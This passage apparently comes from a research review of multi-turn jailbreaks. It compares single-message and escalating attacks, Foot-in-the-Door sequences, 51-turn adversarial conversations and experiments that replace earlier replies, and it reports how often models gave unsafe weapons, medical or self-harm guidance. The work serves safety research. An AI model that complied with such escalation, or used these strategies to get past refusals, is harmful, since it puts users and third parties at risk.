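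The models also had more trouble understanding the attacks when they were split over several turns. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of them in one message and 58.6% over several turns. Among the attacks that a model understood, success rates were 28.7% in one message and 36.1% over several turns. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks may be more effective when models understand them. However, a model didn't always understand the same attacks in both formats, so this comparison no longer uses identical sets of prompts.

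The format also affected safety filters, but there it favoured the defender. The researchers' own filter, running on GPT-4, let through 14.1% of the attacks sent in one message and none of those split across several. It blocked a conversation if it flagged any message in it, so each extra turn gave it another chance to catch the attack.

Ha and colleagues found that multi-turn jailbreaks written by people could succeed up to 17.5 percentage points more often when rewritten as single prompts.

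The closest recent test on current models involves ordinary users rather than attackers. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, wrote 195 conversations of three or four turns in which an innocent request becomes dangerous because of something earlier. For example, a user who has cut raw chicken on a board later asks about preparing tomatoes on it. The researchers gave 16 models the user's messages and pictures either one turn at a time or all in one message. The table shows results for six of the models:

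| Model | Safe over several turns (%) | Change when sent as one message (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.0 | −9.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30.6 | −10.8 |

Seven models were safer when given a single message instead of a conversation, and nine were less safe, with an average change of about −1 point. Putting all the evidence in one message did not reliably help models detect a risk, even though the scoring should have favoured the single message, because a conversation counted as safe only if none of its replies gave unsafe advice. The three largest drops were all in open-weight models, which may have had more trouble following a long message with several pictures.

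*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no consistent difference between single exchanges and longer runs in how often eight models refused harmful agent tasks. Four models refused more often in single exchanges and the other four in longer runs. This comparison is looser because the prompts and tools differed as well as the number of turns.

These results count against explanations that require separate turns. If a model failed to refuse simply because the request came on the fifth turn, or because it was staying consistent with replies marked as its own, the same attack should work much less well as a single message. The results agree with the Microsoft experiment, in which most of the escalation attacks still worked as a single message. An attacker may still need a conversation to find out what works, even if the resulting text can then be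 sent all at once.

Experiments that added a single harmless exchange fit this too, and they suggest that an extra turn doesn't weaken refusals by itself. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless first exchange made models less likely to answer the next request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tracked a signal related to refusal inside a model and found that it fell only from 93.0% to 89.5% when a harmless exchange on the same subject came before an openly harmful request.

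### Repeating a request and building up to it

If the number of tries or turns were what mattered, asking for the same thing over and over should work about as well as building up to it. The systematic review by Li and colleagues includes a test of this on four models from 2024. An attacker asked for the harmful content once, repeated the request with small changes after each refusal, or used gradual escalation. According to the review, the repeated requests and the escalation produced conversations of similar length. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

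| Model | Asked once | Request repeated | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Rewording a refused request in the same conversation raised the success rate by only two to six percentage points. Even two independent tries would have raised it more on all four models, with GPT-4o going from 12% to about 23%. Rewording may help so little because earlier refusals in the conversation make further refusals more likely.

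Escalation's lead over repetition is harder to measure. The escalation method was Foot-in-the-Door, whose high success rates in MT-JailBench depended heavily on a lenient judge. Lenient judging could also have inflated the last column more than the others, because escalation produces more replies that approach the harmful subject without giving usable help.

A second experiment in the review kept the number of turns the same and changed only the questions before the harmful request. These questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in random order. Averaged over seven older open-weight models, the final request succeeded 89% of the time after the rising sequence, 77% after the mild one and 60% after the random one. Results varied widely between models. On both Vicuna models, mild questions worked exactly as well as rising ones, while on Llama-3 the request succeeded 46% of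 the time after mild questions and 82% after rising ones.

Neither dilution nor unfamiliar length predicts these differences, because the conversations had the same number of turns and, according to the review, about the same amount of text. Precedent could explain why random order did worst overall, since a very harmful question near the start would probably draw a refusal, which the model would then read on every later turn. A hidden aim could also explain it, because sudden jumps between mild and harmful questions may make the purpose of the conversation easier to recognise.

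The timing of failures also helps to separate the explanations. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Across all the models tested, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies contained unsafe guidance. If growing context length were the main cause, the rate should not have jumped after one exchange and then fallen after the next.

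Extra chances alone don't explain the jump either. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% became unsafe on the next turn, about twice the failure rate on the first turn. If each turn were just another try, these conversations should have failed no more often than the full set did on the first turn, because the easiest cases had already failed. However, the second message differed from the first and may have been more effective.

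### A persistent user over 51 turns

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in much longer conversations. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the original aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

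The study measures conversation length as depth, which counts both user messages and replies. The user's first message is at depth 0 and the first reply is at depth 1, so a reply at depth *d* belongs to turn (*d* + 1)/2. Depth 11 is therefore in the sixth turn, and depth 101 is in the 51st.

In the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative replies at each step, and the simulated user wrote two alternative messages in response to each. By the sixth turn, each starting point had branched into 2,048 paths. Salmani and Lewis repeated this ten times for each model and request. Branching to the 51st turn would have been impossible, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request. The table shows the percentage of safe replies:

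| Model and request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The safe-reply rate averaged 96% on the first turn, 49% on the sixth and about 30% on the 51st, so most of the fall came in the first five added turns. The first-turn figures in the short test come from only 20 replies per model and request, so a rate of 100% doesn't rule out an occasional failure.

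Extra attempts alone would not produce this decline, so something about the later turns made each reply more likely to be unsafe. The percentages describe the replies at a given turn, not the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply so far. If each turn were an independent attempt with the same chance of drawing an unsafe reply, about 96% of replies would still be safe on the 51st turn, even though most conversations would have included an unsafe reply by then.

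Replies could have become less safe because the simulated user became more aggressive, so Salmani and Lewis also had the classifier label the user's messages. Over the long conversations, the share of safe user messages generally rose while the share of safe replies kept falling. If a reply depended only on the latest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies. The continued decline suggests that the model was also responding to earlier text, such as the original request and its own unsafe answers.

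The decline also starts early, which favors history over length as the explanation. Safety began to fall around depth 3 or 4, which is the second reply or the user message after it. The conversation is still very short at that point, and padding experiments suggest that so little neutral text would rarely overcome a refusal. But the conversation already contains the harmful request, a reply to it and at least one attempt by the user to get around that reply.

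The steep early fall doesn't rule out dilution, because dilution can also have most of its effect in the first few turns. Length and history grow together in this design, and Salmani and Lewis say they did not separate the effects of turn count, accumulated user messages and earlier replies.

They also caution that a user message the classifier labels safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. For example, a short follow-up can look harmless by itself and still ask for the next part of a dangerous answer. The user's messages may therefore have become better disguised, or more effective, as the classifier rated them safer.

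The safe-reply rates also depend on the classifier. Salmani and Lewis note that other judges might treat partial compliance or ambiguous medical information differently, and that an increasingly adversarial conversation could influence how the classifier scores a reply. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many harmless replies in one of Song and colleagues' tests, while classifiers tend to miss more unsafe text as the input grows. These errors work in opposite directions, so the real decline could be larger or smaller than measured.

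Persistence had a far larger effect here than in the review by Li and colleagues, where repeating a request added at most six points. The simulated user could change its approach, whereas the repeated requests in the review changed only slightly. The conversations also continued after an unsafe reply, which left harmful answers in the context for the model to build on. Most attack programs stop at the first success, so a rate measured at a fixed turn in their conversations would not include this effect.

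### Replacing the model's earlier replies

To separate the effect of length from that of precedent, an experiment has to change the earlier replies and little else. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* partly meets this requirement. It found that removing the conversation history lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B by 25.5 percentage points, and that shuffling or shortening the history also reduced compliance with the same final request.

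Removing the whole history takes away the user's earlier messages, the model's replies and most of the length, so several explanations predict that the attack will succeed less often. Shuffling the history is more informative because it changes the order but keeps the same text. If dilution alone explains the attack's success, the order should matter little. But the effect of a precedent may depend on which reply comes last, and a disguise may work only if the conversation makes sense.

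Research on ordinary tasks offers a better method. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why models do worse when a user reveals a task over several turns. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on six kinds of task, such as coding and mathematics. After each conversation, they sent the same user messages again, but replaced every reply before the last with a short, neutral acknowledgement and had the model generate only the final answer.

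Replacing earlier replies with a short acknowledgement raised the final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set of 264, the researchers also tested the acknowledgement repeated to match the original reply's word count. The score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the earlier replies, not their length, had evidently been lowering the score.

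The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the full task in one message. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, which can inflate this figure, as repeated attempts do in many jailbreak comparisons. To allow for that, they also reran some conversations on Qwen3-14B without edits, and editing helped more than rerunning alone.

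Models can often do without their earlier replies in everyday conversations too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier replies in real chat logs with a placeholder and had four models answer. GPT-5 judged the new answers somewhat lower in quality but about as on topic. In some of the original conversations, the model had repeated an error from its earlier answer. Models could carry over harmful compliance in the same way, but the study did not test safety.

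Statistics can partly separate the two influences where an experiment isn't possible. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots, and had current models write the next reply after seeing different amounts of the earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages, up from 30.0% without them.

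For GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues then controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of replies discouraging harm by about four, but had no clear effect on replies that facilitated harm. Earlier replies of the same kind therefore don't account for all of the change, at least in very long conversations. But the extra messages also gave the model more information about the user, so the remaining effect is not necessarily due to length.

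The replacement method would work on jailbreaks too. Researchers could take successful attacks, keep the user's messages, and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text, either of the same length or shorter. They would need to rerun the attacks unchanged for comparison, since some would fail the second time anyway. They would also need to check that the final request still made sense without the replies it referred to. If the model refused much more often with neutral text of the same length than in the unchanged reruns, the content of its earlier replies would be part of why the attacks worked. If it refused more often only with the shorter text, dilution would be the better explanation.
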